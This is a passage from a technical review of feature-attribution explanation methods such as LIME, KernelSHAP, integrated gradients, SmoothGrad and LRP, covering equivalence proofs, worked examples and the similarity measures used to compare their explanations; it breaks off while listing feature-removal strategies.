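Han and colleagues define the gradient-matching loss with $g(x_\xi)$, but their proof for integrated gradients uses $g(\xi)$, which treats the multipliers themselves as the inputs of $g$. With $g(x_\xi)$, the gradient of $g$ also acquires the factor $x_i$, so the factor cancels and the solution is the average gradient alone. On the linear model $2x_1 + 0.5x_2$ at (1, 10), the loss with $g(\xi)$ gives (2, 5), while $g(x_\xi)$ gives (2, 0.5), the same as vanilla gradients. This choice alone therefore determines whether the result measures contribution or sensitivity. Han and colleagues discuss the choice and show that LIME and KernelSHAP also use $g(\xi)$. But their validity condition refers to $g(x_\xi)$, so the usual versions of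 all three methods fail it on continuous data.

The framework's summary uses one random multiplier for all features, whereas the proof uses a list of multipliers. If the entries of the list were independent, the altered inputs would fill a box instead of a line. For $x_1^2x_2$ at (1, 1), the scores would be (0.5, 0.33) instead of (0.67, 0.33), and they would no longer sum to the output. The theorem holds if all entries are equal in each draw but are treated as separate variables in the differentiation.

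Theorem 2 covers LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion. For LIME and KernelSHAP it holds almost by definition, since both fit a linear function by least squares. Sampling masks in proportion to their weights and fitting an ordinary regression gives, on average, the same solution as sampling masks uniformly and fitting a weighted regression. No probability distribution can reproduce the infinite weights KernelSHAP puts on the full and empty masks, so the exact fit at those two masks must be a separate constraint.

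Occlusion fits less naturally. Each of its masks has a single 1 and so keeps only one feature, but the proof compares $g$ with the drop in output when that feature is removed, not with the output at the mask. Fitting $g$ to the outputs at the masks would measure what each feature achieves alone. In the earlier study-room example, this would give the book, desk and lamp (3, 0, 0) instead of occlusion's (5, 2, 2).

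### No free lunch

If all these methods approximate the same model, one might expect them to agree. Han and colleagues use the framework to argue the opposite for non-linear models. They define the distance between a model and the class of simple functions as the worst error of the best simple function:

$$d(f, \mathcal{G}) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_{x} \, \ell(f, g, x)$$

Under their "no free lunch" theorem, if an explanation $g^*$ has a loss of at most some small $\epsilon$ throughout its own neighbourhood, there is always another neighbourhood in which its worst loss is at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$. To prove this, they build a neighbourhood that stretches from $x$ to the input at which $g^*$ is most wrong. The worst loss there is the worst loss of $g^*$ anywhere, which cannot be smaller than $d(f, \mathcal{G})$, the worst loss of the best simple function.

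Suppose the model is $f(x) = x^2$ on inputs from 0 to 1, and the simple functions are straight lines with an intercept. The line $x - 1/8$ has the smallest maximum error, 1/8. To explain the prediction at $x = 1$, vanilla gradients returns the slope 2. The line with this slope through the explained point closely matches the curve near $x = 1$ but is wrong by 1 at the baseline, $x = 0$. Integrated gradients returns 1, and the line with this slope through the same point is exact at both ends but wrong by 1/4 in the middle. Each line is accurate where its method is designed to match the model, but the slopes differ by a factor of two.

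This is why we should expect disagreement on non-linear models, because there is no general reason for methods that fit lines to different parts of a curve to produce the same line. But the theorem doesn't prove that any particular pair of methods disagrees. It compares one explanation with the model, not two explanations with each other, and the bad neighbourhood is built around the worst point, which may be far from any point a real method uses. When the model is linear, $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ is zero and the theorem implies nothing.

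Han and colleagues also tested the framework on two tabular datasets. One had 2,938 records on life expectancy by country, with 20 features, and the other had 9,871 applications for home-equity credit, with 24 features. For each dataset, they trained a linear or logistic regression and three neural networks, with three, five and eight hidden layers. They explained 100 random test points with seven methods (all but C-LIME), first with standard software and then by solving the approximation problem numerically, using 1,000 perturbations wherever a method needed them. The two versions of each method gave very similar explanations. SmoothGrad and vanilla gradients gave explanations similar to each other, and the explanations from the other five methods formed a second group.

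The match between the two versions is good evidence that the derivations are right. The two groups are weaker evidence about non-linear models, because a purely linear model would have produced the same groups and these networks were probably close to linear. On life expectancy, the networks' mean squared test errors were between 0.000081 and 0.000082, compared with 0.000098 for the linear regression. On credit, all three networks classified 75% of the test cases correctly, compared with 74% for the logistic regression.

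A further experiment by Han and colleagues bears more directly on the theorem. They altered the features that each explanation ranked lowest and measured how much the prediction changed, since altering unimportant features should have little effect. When they set those features to zero, the five methods of the second group did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, SmoothGrad and vanilla gradients did best. Methods did better when the test used the same kind of altered input they had examined, so it couldn't compare the groups fairly.

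### SmoothGrad between C-LIME and vanilla gradients

SmoothGrad and C-LIME use the same noisy inputs but process them differently. SmoothGrad averages derivatives, while C-LIME fits a regression to outputs and needs no derivatives. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved that they nevertheless converge to the same explanation as the number of samples grows. With noisy inputs $a$ drawn from a Gaussian centred on $x$, both tend to

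$$\phi_i = \frac{\mathrm{cov}\bigl(a_i, f(a)\bigr)}{\sigma^2}$$

The proof starts from the slope of a least-squares line, which is the covariance of input and output divided by the variance of the input. By Stein's lemma, the covariance between a Gaussian variable and a function of it equals the variable's variance times the function's average derivative. Dividing by the variance leaves the average derivative, which is SmoothGrad.

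Agarwal and colleagues state the theorem for any function, but it relies on Stein's lemma, which fails for functions that jump. For example, suppose a model returns 0 below a threshold and 1 above it, and the input is exactly at the threshold with $\sigma = 1$. SmoothGrad returns 0 because the derivative is zero wherever it exists, while C-LIME fits a rising line to the step and returns about 0.40. The equivalence therefore fails for decision trees, which consist entirely of such steps, but holds for networks without jumps, including those with kinks.

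The agreement also holds only on average. The number of samples that guarantees a given accuracy grows with the logarithm of the number of features for SmoothGrad, but for C-LIME the bound has the number of features as a factor. In practice, far fewer samples were enough than the bounds require. Agarwal and colleagues trained small networks on simulated data with two features, on Polish company bankruptcies and on online shopping sessions. On all three, the two methods gave nearly identical explanations with as few as 100 perturbations. They needed more to agree on a bankruptcy model whose training was cut short, at 86% accuracy instead of 96%.

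Such an equivalence lets researchers apply results about one method to the other. Agarwal and colleagues bounded how much a SmoothGrad explanation can change between nearby inputs if the model's gradient never exceeds some maximum size. The same bound applied to C-LIME, which gave them the first proof of stability for any version of LIME. The result does not extend to ordinary LIME, which uses masks, distance weights and a penalty that C-LIME leaves out.

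SmoothGrad approaches vanilla gradients as the noise level $\sigma$ goes to zero, but this limit alone doesn't show how close the two methods are at the noise levels people use. How fast the gap closes depends on the model. If the model is quadratic, its derivatives are linear, so the noise averages out and the two methods agree at every $\sigma$. For $x_1^2x_2$ at (1, 1), the derivative with respect to $x_2$ is $x_1^2$, whose average over the noise is $1 + \sigma^2$. Vanilla gradients returns 1, while SmoothGrad returns 1.01 at $\sigma = 0.1$ and 1.25 at $\sigma = 0.5$. Convergence can fail at a kink, where there may be no single gradient.

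### Gradient × input and layer-wise relevance propagation

Some equivalences depend on how a network is built. Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the output and passes it back through the network. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed. Let $u_i$ be the activation of a unit, $w_{ij}$ its weight into unit $j$ of the next layer, and $b_j$ the bias of unit $j$, a constant that the network adds to the weighted sum. The rule is

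$$r_i = \sum_j \frac{u_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, r_j, \qquad z_j = \sum_i u_i w_{ij} + b_j$$

The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by nearly zero. With $\epsilon = 0$, the rule is called LRP-0.

The LRP formula contains no derivatives, but Ancona and colleagues proved that it amounts to backpropagation with the derivative of each unit's response $h(z)$ replaced by the ratio $h(z)/z$, and the result multiplied by the input. A ReLU returns $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise, so its derivative and its ratio are both 1 when the unit is active and both 0 when it isn't. LRP-0 is therefore identical to gradient × input in a network whose only non-linear units are ReLUs. For a sigmoid, an S-shaped unit that returns 0.5 at $z = 0$, the two quantities can differ greatly. At $z = 0.01$, the derivative is about 0.25 and the ratio is about 50. Ancona and colleagues found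 that LRP gave meaningless scores for sigmoid networks.

The literature disagrees about whether the network may have biases. Sarpong and Commey state the equivalence only for networks without them. The proof by Ancona and colleagues allows biases, provided that the denominator includes them. So does the earlier proof in *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), which takes $\epsilon$ to zero. A single unit shows what is at stake. Let the model be $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ at (1, 1), where the output is 2:

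- Gradient × input returns (2, 1).
- LRP-0 with the bias in the denominator also returns (2, 1). The scores sum to 3, and the bias absorbs the remaining −1.
- LRP-0 without the bias in the denominator returns (1.33, 0.67), which sums to the output.

Biases therefore do not break the equivalence under the stated rule, but they do prevent the scores from summing to the output.

A non-zero $\epsilon$ breaks the equivalence. In the example, $\epsilon = 0.5$ reduces the scores to (1.6, 0.8). With a single unit only the scale changes, but in a deep network the reduction is greatest for units with $z$ close to zero, so the ranking can change too. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) relies on this difference, preferring LRP with a non-zero $\epsilon$ because gradient × input is noisy in deep networks. Deng and colleagues nevertheless restate the equivalence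 for LRP with $\epsilon$ without requiring $\epsilon$ to be negligible.

In a ReLU network without biases, integrated gradients with a zero baseline equals gradient × input. Doubling the input doubles the activation of every unit and leaves the same units active, so the gradient is constant along the line from zero to the input. Ancona and colleagues proved the corresponding result for DeepLIFT. With the bias of −1 in the example above, the unit is inactive over the first third of the line, so integrated gradients returns (1.33, 0.67), while gradient × input returns (2, 1). Networks in use generally have biases, so the equality mostly helps predict when the methods will give similar results.

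### What LIME's weights turn it into

As the study-room example showed, LIME's regression gives the Banzhaf or Shapley value under suitable weights. These results, from Covert and colleagues, require fitting the regression to every mask with no penalty. LIME's default weights don't exactly match those needed for either value.

A separate analysis of LIME for images arrives at the Banzhaf value from another direction. *What does LIME really see in images?* derives the coefficients that LIME approaches as the number of masks grows. If the width of the distance weighting is also very large, so that all masks count equally, the score of superpixel $j$ becomes

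$$\phi_j = 2\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f \mid z_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f]\bigr)$$

Each superpixel is on in half of the masks, so this equals the average output with the superpixel on minus the average output with it off, which is the Banzhaf value.

The same paper analyses a shape detector, for which the choice of weights visibly affects the scores. The detector returns 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is brighter than a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Suppose that the shape is present and spreads over $p$ superpixels, and that a masked superpixel turns black. With large widths, LIME gives each of these superpixels a score of about $1/2^{p-1}$, and experiments with the default width matched this. The Shapley value gives each of them $1/p$. For a shape spread over five superpixels, the scores are about 0.06 for LIME and 0.2 for Shapley. Both methods give equal scores to the five superpixels, so their rankings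 agree perfectly, but the Shapley values are about three times as large. Integrated gradients returns zero for every pixel, because the detector's output is constant except where it jumps.

The resemblance between image LIME and integrated gradients on smoother models rests on an exact result for linear models. If the model is linear in the pixels, LIME's score for a superpixel is the sum, over its pixels, of each weight times the difference between the pixel and its replacement, regardless of the width of the distance weighting. For a non-linear model, *What does LIME really see in images?* replaces the model with a linear function whose weights are the average gradients on the line between the replacement image and the original. LIME's scores for that function are the integrated gradients summed over each superpixel. For the two to match, integrated gradients must use LIME's replacement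 image as its baseline. By default, that image fills each superpixel with its own average colour.

The approximation's accuracy depends on the model. The test took the five highest-scoring superpixels under each method, for 1,000 images per data set, and compared them using the Jaccard index, the number of superpixels on both lists divided by the number on either. On small images, the index fell from 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer to 0.71 for a network with 12 layers. On larger photographs, it was between 0.35 and 0.43 for three much deeper networks, compared with an index of about 0.05 expected by chance. The methods therefore typically shared two or three of their top five superpixels on these networks. Even where the lists overlapped, the scores differed considerably. The approximation also fails for models without useful gradients. On a random forest, which combines many decision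 trees, integrated gradients is zero everywhere, whereas LIME is not.

### Two functions by hand

None of these results relates integrated gradients to both vanilla gradients and KernelSHAP on a general model. Two small functions show why it is hard to give a fixed ranking of how similar the three methods are to each other. We use a baseline of zero throughout and divide each explanation by its total, so that we compare only proportions.

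With a single baseline, the methods other than LIME differ mainly in where they take the derivatives. If the baseline and the input are opposite corners of a box, vanilla gradients takes the derivative at the input's corner, and SmoothGrad averages it over random points around that corner. Integrated gradients averages it along the diagonal. KernelSHAP switches features on one at a time, which moves the input along the box's edges, so each score averages the derivative over edges. LIME with on/off masks uses only the outputs at the corners.

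The first function is the earlier example $f = x_1^2x_2$, with derivatives $2x_1x_2$ and $x_1^2$. At the input (1, 1), the calculation goes as follows:

- **Vanilla gradients:** The scores of 2 and 1 rescale to (0.67, 0.33).
- **SmoothGrad, $\sigma = 0.5$:** The average of $2(1+\varepsilon_1)(1+\varepsilon_2)$ is 2, because the noise terms are independent and have mean zero. The average of $(1+\varepsilon_1)^2$ is $1 + 0.25$. Dividing 2 and 1.25 by 3.25 gives (0.62, 0.38).
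- **Integrated gradients:** At the point $(\alpha, \alpha)$ on the diagonal, the derivatives are $2\alpha^2$ and $\alpha^2$. Their averages are 2/3 and 1/3.
- **KernelSHAP:** The output is 1 with both features on and 0 otherwise, so whichever feature arrives second receives the whole change. Each arrives second in half of the orders, which gives (0.5, 0.5).
- **LIME:** The weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/4 for masks that keep two, one and no features. The two features play the same role in the four outputs, so they receive the same coefficient $c$, and LIME minimises

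$$(1 - \phi_0 - 2c)^2 + 2\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}(\phi_0 + c)^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}\phi_0^2$$

Setting both derivatives to zero gives $3\phi_0 + 5c = 2$ and $2.25\phi_0 + 3c = 1$, so $\phi_0 = -4/9$ and $c = 2/3$. After rescaling, the scores are (0.5, 0.5).

C-LIME with the same noise as SmoothGrad would return (0.62, 0.38) here. It shares a name and a least-squares fit with LIME, but it belongs with the gradient methods because of how it alters the inputs.

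The second function is $f = x_1x_2$ at (2, 1), with derivatives $x_2$ and $x_1$. Vanilla gradients returns 1 and 2, or (0.33, 0.67) after rescaling. SmoothGrad returns the same at any noise level because the derivatives are linear. On the diagonal, at $(2\alpha, \alpha)$, the derivatives are $\alpha$ and $2\alpha$, which average 1/2 and 1. Integrated gradients multiplies these averages by the distances 2 and 1, so both features score 1. KernelSHAP also gives 1 to each, since the output is 2 with both features on and 0 otherwise. The outputs LIME fits are twice those of the first function, so each coefficient doubles to 4/3. The scores from integrated gradients, KernelSHAP and LIME all rescale to (0.5, 0.5).

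As with the linear model and the minimum, integrated gradients matches vanilla gradients in one case and KernelSHAP in the other. Which one it matches depends on the input as well as the function. The last column of the table repeats the first function at the second input.

| Method | $x_1^2x_2$ at (1, 1) | $x_1x_2$ at (2, 1) | $x_1^2x_2$ at (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradients | (0.67, 0.33) | (0.33, 0.67) | (0.50, 0.50) |
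| SmoothGrad, $\sigma = 0.5$ | (0.62, 0.38) | (0.33, 0.67) | (0.48, 0.52) |
| Integrated gradients | (0.67, 0.33) | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.67, 0.33) |
| KernelSHAP | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) |
| LIME | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) |

In the last column, vanilla gradients matches KernelSHAP exactly, and integrated gradients differs. Each pair of these three methods therefore agrees in one column where the third differs. LIME and KernelSHAP agree in every column, but only because the output is zero unless both features are on, so any weights that treat the features alike give equal scores. But the study-room example showed that different weights can give different proportions.

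Theory guarantees that particular pairs of methods give equal explanations when their conditions hold, and close ones when a model or setting approaches those conditions. It doesn't rank the pairs among the five methods by similarity in general. No such ranking can exist for vanilla gradients, integrated gradients and KernelSHAP, because moving the input from (1, 1) to (2, 1) can change which two of them agree.

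## What it means for two explanations to be structurally similar

A reader can compare explanations by eye when there are only two features, but researchers need a similarity measure for hundreds of features or thousands of predictions. A similarity measure is a rule that turns the comparison into one number. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviews 362 publications on evaluating explanations and lists more than a dozen such measures for feature attributions. Most measures ignore some kinds of difference, so the same pair of explanations can be similar by one measure and dissimilar by another.

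### Seven measures on one pair

Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan, and two methods score five features in the order bankruptcies, salary, credit score, debt and age:

$$a = (20,\ 4,\ 3,\ -2,\ -1), \qquad b = (20,\ -4,\ -3,\ 2,\ 1)$$

| Measure | What it computes | What it ignores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | $\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-b_i)^2}$ | Nothing, but it depends on the units | 10.95 |
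| Cosine similarity | $\sum_i a_ib_i$ divided by the lengths of both lists | Overall size | 0.86 |
| Pearson correlation | Cosine after subtracting each list's own average | Overall size and average | 0.85 |
| Spearman correlation | Pearson correlation of the ranks | Gaps between scores | 0 |
| Kendall correlation | Share of feature pairs in the same order minus share in the opposite order | Gaps between scores | −0.2 |
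| Top-2 overlap (Jaccard) | Features in both top-2 lists divided by features in either | Signs, order, all lower features | 1 |
| Sign agreement | Share of features with the same sign | Size and order | 0.2 |

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared scores. The top-2 lists rank features by the magnitude of their scores. All measures except Euclidean distance have a maximum of 1.

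Cosine similarity is high because bankruptcies add 400 to the sum of products, while the other four features together subtract only 30. Kendall correlation gives every pair of features the same weight. The four pairs that include bankruptcies are in the same order in both lists, and the other six are in opposite orders, so the result is (4 − 6)/10 = −0.2. Someone who wants the main reason for the refusal gets the same answer from both explanations, but an applicant who wants to know whether their salary helped or hurt gets opposite answers.

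Euclidean distance has a different weakness, which is that it depends on the scale of the scores. The distance from $a$ to $2a$ is 20.7, nearly twice the distance from $a$ to $b$, although doubling changes no rank, sign or proportion. Euclidean distance is therefore a poor choice for comparing methods whose scores have different units, such as vanilla gradients and KernelSHAP.

Spearman and Kendall correlation also differ. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses Kendall for individual explanations because it is more sensitive to local swaps. With ten features, swapping two adjacent features lowers Kendall to 0.96 and Spearman only to 0.99. If the top feature drops to the bottom, Kendall falls to 0.60 and Spearman to 0.45. Spearman squares the differences in rank, so one long move lowers the correlation more than many short ones.

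Top-$k$ overlap depends heavily on $k$. Krishna and colleagues measure it by dividing the number of shared features by $k$ instead of using the Jaccard index. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants described by seven features, they set $k = 5$. Two lists of five features out of seven must share at least three, so the lowest possible value is 0.6, and unrelated rankings average 5/7, or 0.71. That average is only slightly below 0.75, the value under which Krishna and colleagues consider disagreement non-trivial. Their rank agreement measure also requires each shared feature to hold the same position. Unrelated rankings average only 1/7 on it, so a value of 0.6 would be far above chance.

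How stable LIME looks can depend on the measure used to compare its explanations. Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, changed two words in a patient's description of heartburn and compared LIME's explanations before and after. Across nine measures, the similarity ranged from 0.10 to 0.90. The lowest value came from a measure labelled Kendall's tau. That name is not enough to identify the measure, because its printed formula counts the positions at which the two lists hold different words, which makes it closer to rank agreement. They also searched for small changes of wording that would push the similarity below 50%. On both of their datasets, every search succeeded under the measure labelled Kendall, and at most 2% succeeded under a weighted Jaccard index.

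### Heatmaps

The measures so far ignore where a feature is. If we shuffle the pixels of two heatmaps in the same way, none of the seven results changes. The structural similarity index (SSIM), which engineers developed for comparing images, does take position into account. It compares a small patch $p$ of one map with the patch $q$ at the same place in the other, and averages the results over all places:

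$$\text{SSIM}(p,q) = \frac{c_1 + 2\,\bar p\,\bar q}{c_1 + \bar p^2 + \bar q^2}\times\frac{c_2 + 2\,\mathrm{cov}(p,q)}{c_2 + \mathrm{var}(p) + \mathrm{var}(q)}$$

Here $\bar p$ and $\bar q$ are the means of the two patches, var is the variance of a patch, and cov is the covariance of the two. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by a number close to zero.

These constants can make empty regions score as similar. For maps scaled from 0 to 1, the customary $c_2$ is 0.0009. With this value, the second factor for two unrelated patches is 0.04 if each has a standard deviation of 0.1, but 0.82 if each has a standard deviation of 0.01. Two heatmaps that are blank almost everywhere can therefore score high even if their bright spots have nothing in common.

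Noise can lower the structural similarity index (SSIM) between two explanations. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) proved that, among maps with fixed patch means and no negative covariance, uncorrelated noise gives the lowest expected absolute SSIM. A low SSIM between two methods may therefore mean only that one of them is noisy. This matters for vanilla gradients, whose maps resemble noise in ReLU networks.

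### Three levels of comparison

Suppose we arrange one method's explanations in a table, with one row per prediction and one column per feature, and do the same for a second method. We can then compare the tables in three ways:

- **Within a prediction:** We compare a row with the matching row. Do the methods give the same account of this applicant?
- **Feature by feature:** We compare a column with the matching column. Does salary score high for the same applicants under both methods?
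- **Geometry:** We compare the distances among the rows of one table with the distances among the rows of the other. Do the methods treat the same applicants as alike?

Two methods can agree perfectly on one level and disagree completely on another. For example, we can apply the earlier model $2x_1 + 0.5x_2$ to three applicants whose features average 0 and 8. We then explain its outputs with integrated gradients, using a baseline of zeros, and with KernelSHAP, using the averages as the baseline.

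| Applicant | Input | Integrated gradients, zeros | KernelSHAP, averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 10) | (2, 5) | (2, 1) |
| 2 | (0.5, 7) | (1, 3.5) | (1, −0.5) |
| 3 | (−1.5, 7) | (−3, 3.5) | (−3, −0.5) |

Integrated gradients and KernelSHAP give $x_1$ the same scores, and their scores for $x_2$ differ by exactly 4 for every applicant, so the correlation across applicants is 1 for each feature. Yet by magnitude, integrated gradients ranks $x_2$ first for all three applicants, while KernelSHAP ranks $x_1$ first. The baseline shifts every $x_2$ score by the same amount, which changes the ranking of features for each applicant but not the correlation across applicants.

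In their simulations, Koenen and Wright correlated each method's scores for a feature with that feature's true effects across 1,000 test cases. Most methods correlated highly with the true effects, and methods that follow the same effects closely also correlate with each other. Koenen and Wright took this to contradict the disagreement problem, but the table suggests that both findings can be true, because Krishna and colleagues measured agreement within predictions. Also, changing the baseline shifts a feature's scores by a constant only in additive models, where each feature has a separate effect. For the model $x_1x_2$, moving the baseline from (0, 0) to $(b_1, b_2)$ changes the Shapley value of $x_1$ from $x_1x_2/2$ to $(x_1-b_1)(x_2+b_2)/2$, and the two need not correlate perfectly. Koenen and Wright's simulations contained no interactions, so they could not show this effect.

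### Comparing geometries

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, measures similarity of geometry. First, we subtract each column's average from its scores. We then multiply every row of a table with every other row, feature by feature, and add up the products. This gives a square table of numbers that are large when two predictions have similar explanations. CKA is the cosine similarity between the square tables of the two methods. If $A$ and $B$ are the centred tables of scores, it equals

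$$\text{CKA}(A,B) = \frac{\lVert A^\top B\rVert_F^2}{\lVert A^\top A\rVert_F\,\lVert B^\top B\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. CKA runs from 0 to 1. For the three applicants it is 1, because centring removes the shift.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) does not depend on which feature received which score. If one method reversed every sign of another, each pair of explanations would have a cosine of −1, but CKA would be 1. CKA would also be 1 if one method gave the same scores as another but consistently attached them to the wrong features. This property is useful for comparing LIME on 50 superpixels with integrated gradients on 50,000 pixels, since the two tables of scores must cover the same predictions but can have different features.

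CKA can also be low when every pair of explanations looks nearly identical. Suppose two methods explain four predictions as follows:

- Method A: (10, 1), (10, 1), (10, −1), (10, −1)
- Method B: (10, 1), (10, −1), (10, 1), (10, −1)

The cosine is at least 0.98 for every prediction, because both methods always give the first feature a score of 10. But CKA is 0, because A gives similar explanations for the first and second predictions, while B does so for the first and third. For vanilla gradients on a linear model, neither CKA nor the feature-wise correlation is defined, because the scores are the same for every prediction and centring leaves only zeros.

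CKA can be high by chance, so a high value should be compared with a chance baseline. For two tables of independent random scores with $n$ predictions and $d$ features, CKA averages roughly $d/(n+d)$, which is 0.01 for 1,000 predictions and 10 features but 0.89 for 100 predictions and 784 pixels. Real scores usually vary in far fewer independent ways than there are pixels, so this formula can overstate the chance value. Shuffling the predictions in one table and recomputing CKA many times gives a safer estimate.

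The choice of level also affects which methods appear to belong together. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared twelve methods that score training documents instead of input features. For each of several similarity measures, they built a tree that groups similar methods. Trees from two measures of geometry correlated at about 0.70, and trees from different rank measures at about 0.57 to 0.61, but trees from measures of different kinds correlated at only about 0.02 to 0.30. This evidence is indirect for feature attribution, partly because they applied CKA to the representations behind the scores, not to the scores themselves.

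### Absolute values, scales and patches

Researchers often process explanations before comparing them. Taking absolute values, which is common for heatmaps, can change the result completely. It turns both loan explanations into (20, 4, 3, 2, 1), so they match perfectly on every measure.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones, layer by layer starting from the output, and compared the explanations before and after. For integrated gradients on an image classifier, the Spearman correlation between absolute scores stayed high. When the scores kept their signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also reports a Spearman correlation close to zero after randomising the last layer,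 for integrated gradients computed without the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$.

That factor helps explain the high correlation of absolute scores. Suppose 80% of an image's pixels are black and the baseline is also black, so these pixels score exactly zero under any method with this factor. Suppose the other 20% receive unrelated random scores with random signs in each of two maps. The expected Spearman correlation between the maps is 0 with signs and about 0.98 with absolute values. With absolute values, the zeros rank below the other pixels in both maps, so the correlation mostly reflects which pixels are black.

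Absolute values also make a test of signs meaningless. Manna and Sett (2024), in *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes*, trained chest X-ray classifiers with and without differential privacy, a technique that adds noise during training to protect individual records. They then checked whether a method gave scores with the same signs for both versions of a classifier, allowing at most 15% mismatches. Integrated gradients failed, with over 45% of signs mismatched, close to the 50% that random signs would produce. Saliency passed on every image, but it could not have failed, because it takes the absolute value of the gradient and so has no negative scores.

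Rescaling explanations can change some measures of their similarity but not others. Dividing an explanation by its largest magnitude leaves cosine similarity, ranks and signs unchanged. Min–max scaling, which makes the scores run from 0 to 1, moves the zero point and so can change cosine similarity. For example, the opposite explanations (1, −1) and (−1, 1) become (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their cosine similarity rises from −1 to 0. Their Pearson correlation stays at −1 because it doesn't depend on the average score. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) turns heatmaps into probability distributions to compare them with maps of where people look. Probabilities can't be negative, so this kind of comparison needs an explicit rule for negative scores.

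Averaging pixels into patches can make two maps more similar by removing noise. Suppose the maps share a signal that is constant within each patch, and every pixel in each map also has independent noise with 99 times the variance of the signal. The correlation between the maps is 0.01 across pixels, but rises to 0.80 after averaging over patches of 20 by 20 pixels. If the maps instead share a fine pattern of alternating positive and negative scores, averaging cancels that pattern and can leave only the parts on which the maps differ.

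Krishna and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP on superpixels, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad on pixels. They suggest that the size of the image units may affect agreement. The calculation above makes that plausible, but their comparison cannot establish it because the two results differ in both methods and units.

### Many features

When two lists of scores are long and unrelated, their cosine is almost always close to zero. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives the typical size of the cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions as $1/\sqrt{d}$. Manna and Sett conclude that cosine is unsuitable for comparing explanations with many features and use Kendall correlation instead.

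A useful similarity measure should score unrelated explanations near zero, and the more tightly those scores cluster there, the easier it is to recognise a real relation. Cosines between random vectors cluster more tightly around zero as the number of dimensions grows, and *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) uses this to build a significance test. With 768 dimensions, the cosine between random vectors has a standard deviation of 0.036, so over 99.7% of random pairs fall within about 0.11 of zero. With seven features, the standard deviation is 0.38, so a cosine of 0.5 is weak evidence that two explanations are related.

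Like cosine similarity, Kendall correlation concentrates near zero when the rankings are unrelated. With 768 features, its standard deviation is 0.024, smaller than that of cosine. Rejecting cosine because unrelated vectors are nearly orthogonal would therefore mean rejecting Kendall correlation too.

*High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) warns of a related problem: cosine values become hard to tell apart in high dimensions. This matters for a search engine that must rank thousands of nearly unrelated documents by small differences in cosine. It is much less of a problem when judging whether two explanations of one prediction are related at all.

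The expected cosine similarity between unrelated explanations is zero only if positive and negative scores balance. *Interpreting the Curse of Dimensionality from Distance Concentration and Manifold Effect* (2024) derives the limit of the cosine as the number of features grows, for independent scores drawn uniformly from an interval. The limit is 0 for scores between −1 and 1, but 0.75 for scores between 0 and 1. Taking absolute values turns the first case into the second, so two unsigned heatmaps with a cosine of 0.75 may be unrelated. Pearson correlation avoids this problem by subtracting each heatmap's average score.

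The number of features can also overstate the amount of independent information. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 scores. If they were all independent, the cosine would have a standard deviation of 0.0045, and a cosine of 0.1 would be 22 standard deviations from zero. But if the scores are constant within patches of 16 by 16 pixels, there are only 196 independent values. The standard deviation is then 0.07, and a cosine of 0.1 is well within the range of chance.

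### What a claim of similarity must state

Anyone who claims that two methods give similar explanations must specify at least the level of comparison, the measure, the preprocessing and the value of the measure expected by chance. Specifying the measure includes giving its formula and settings, such as $k$, and specifying the preprocessing includes giving the treatment of signs and the size of the image units.

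The appropriate chance value depends on the claim. Random scores are a weak standard because almost any two heatmaps of the same photograph share some outlines. For images, an edge map is a more demanding reference. Adebayo and colleagues found that an edge detector's output looks strikingly similar to some heatmaps, even though the detector uses neither the model nor its training data. For any kind of data, a researcher can also compare one method's explanation of a prediction with the other method's explanation of a different prediction. In the example with four predictions, these mismatched pairs also have a cosine of at least 0.98, so the high cosine is not evidence that the methods agree about any particular prediction.

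"Integrated gradients and KernelSHAP are 80% similar" is too vague to test. A testable version would be "Over 500 predictions, the median Spearman correlation between the two methods' signed scores was 0.8 for the same prediction, compared with 0.3 for mismatched predictions."

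## Experiments that change one design choice at a time

If LIME and KernelSHAP disagree about a prediction, the cause may be how they remove features, how they weight the masks, or both. To separate these causes, an experiment must compare methods that differ in only one choice. Covert and colleagues did this by varying removal strategies and summary techniques independently. In experiments posted in 2020 and published in a journal in 2021, they tested 80 combinations, 68 of them new.

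### Thirty ways to explain an income prediction

The most detailed comparison used census data. Covert and colleagues trained LightGBM, a program that combines many small decision trees, to predict from 12 features whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They then combined five summary techniques with six removal strategies:

- **Default values:** use the mean of a continuous feature or the most common value of a discrete one.
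- **Uniform:** average over values drawn evenly from the feature's range.
- **Product of marginals:** draw each removed feature separately from the data.
- **Joint marginal:** draw all removed features together from one person in the data.
- **Surrogate:** train a second model to match the first model's predictions when features are missing.
- **Separate models:** train a new model for every subset of features.

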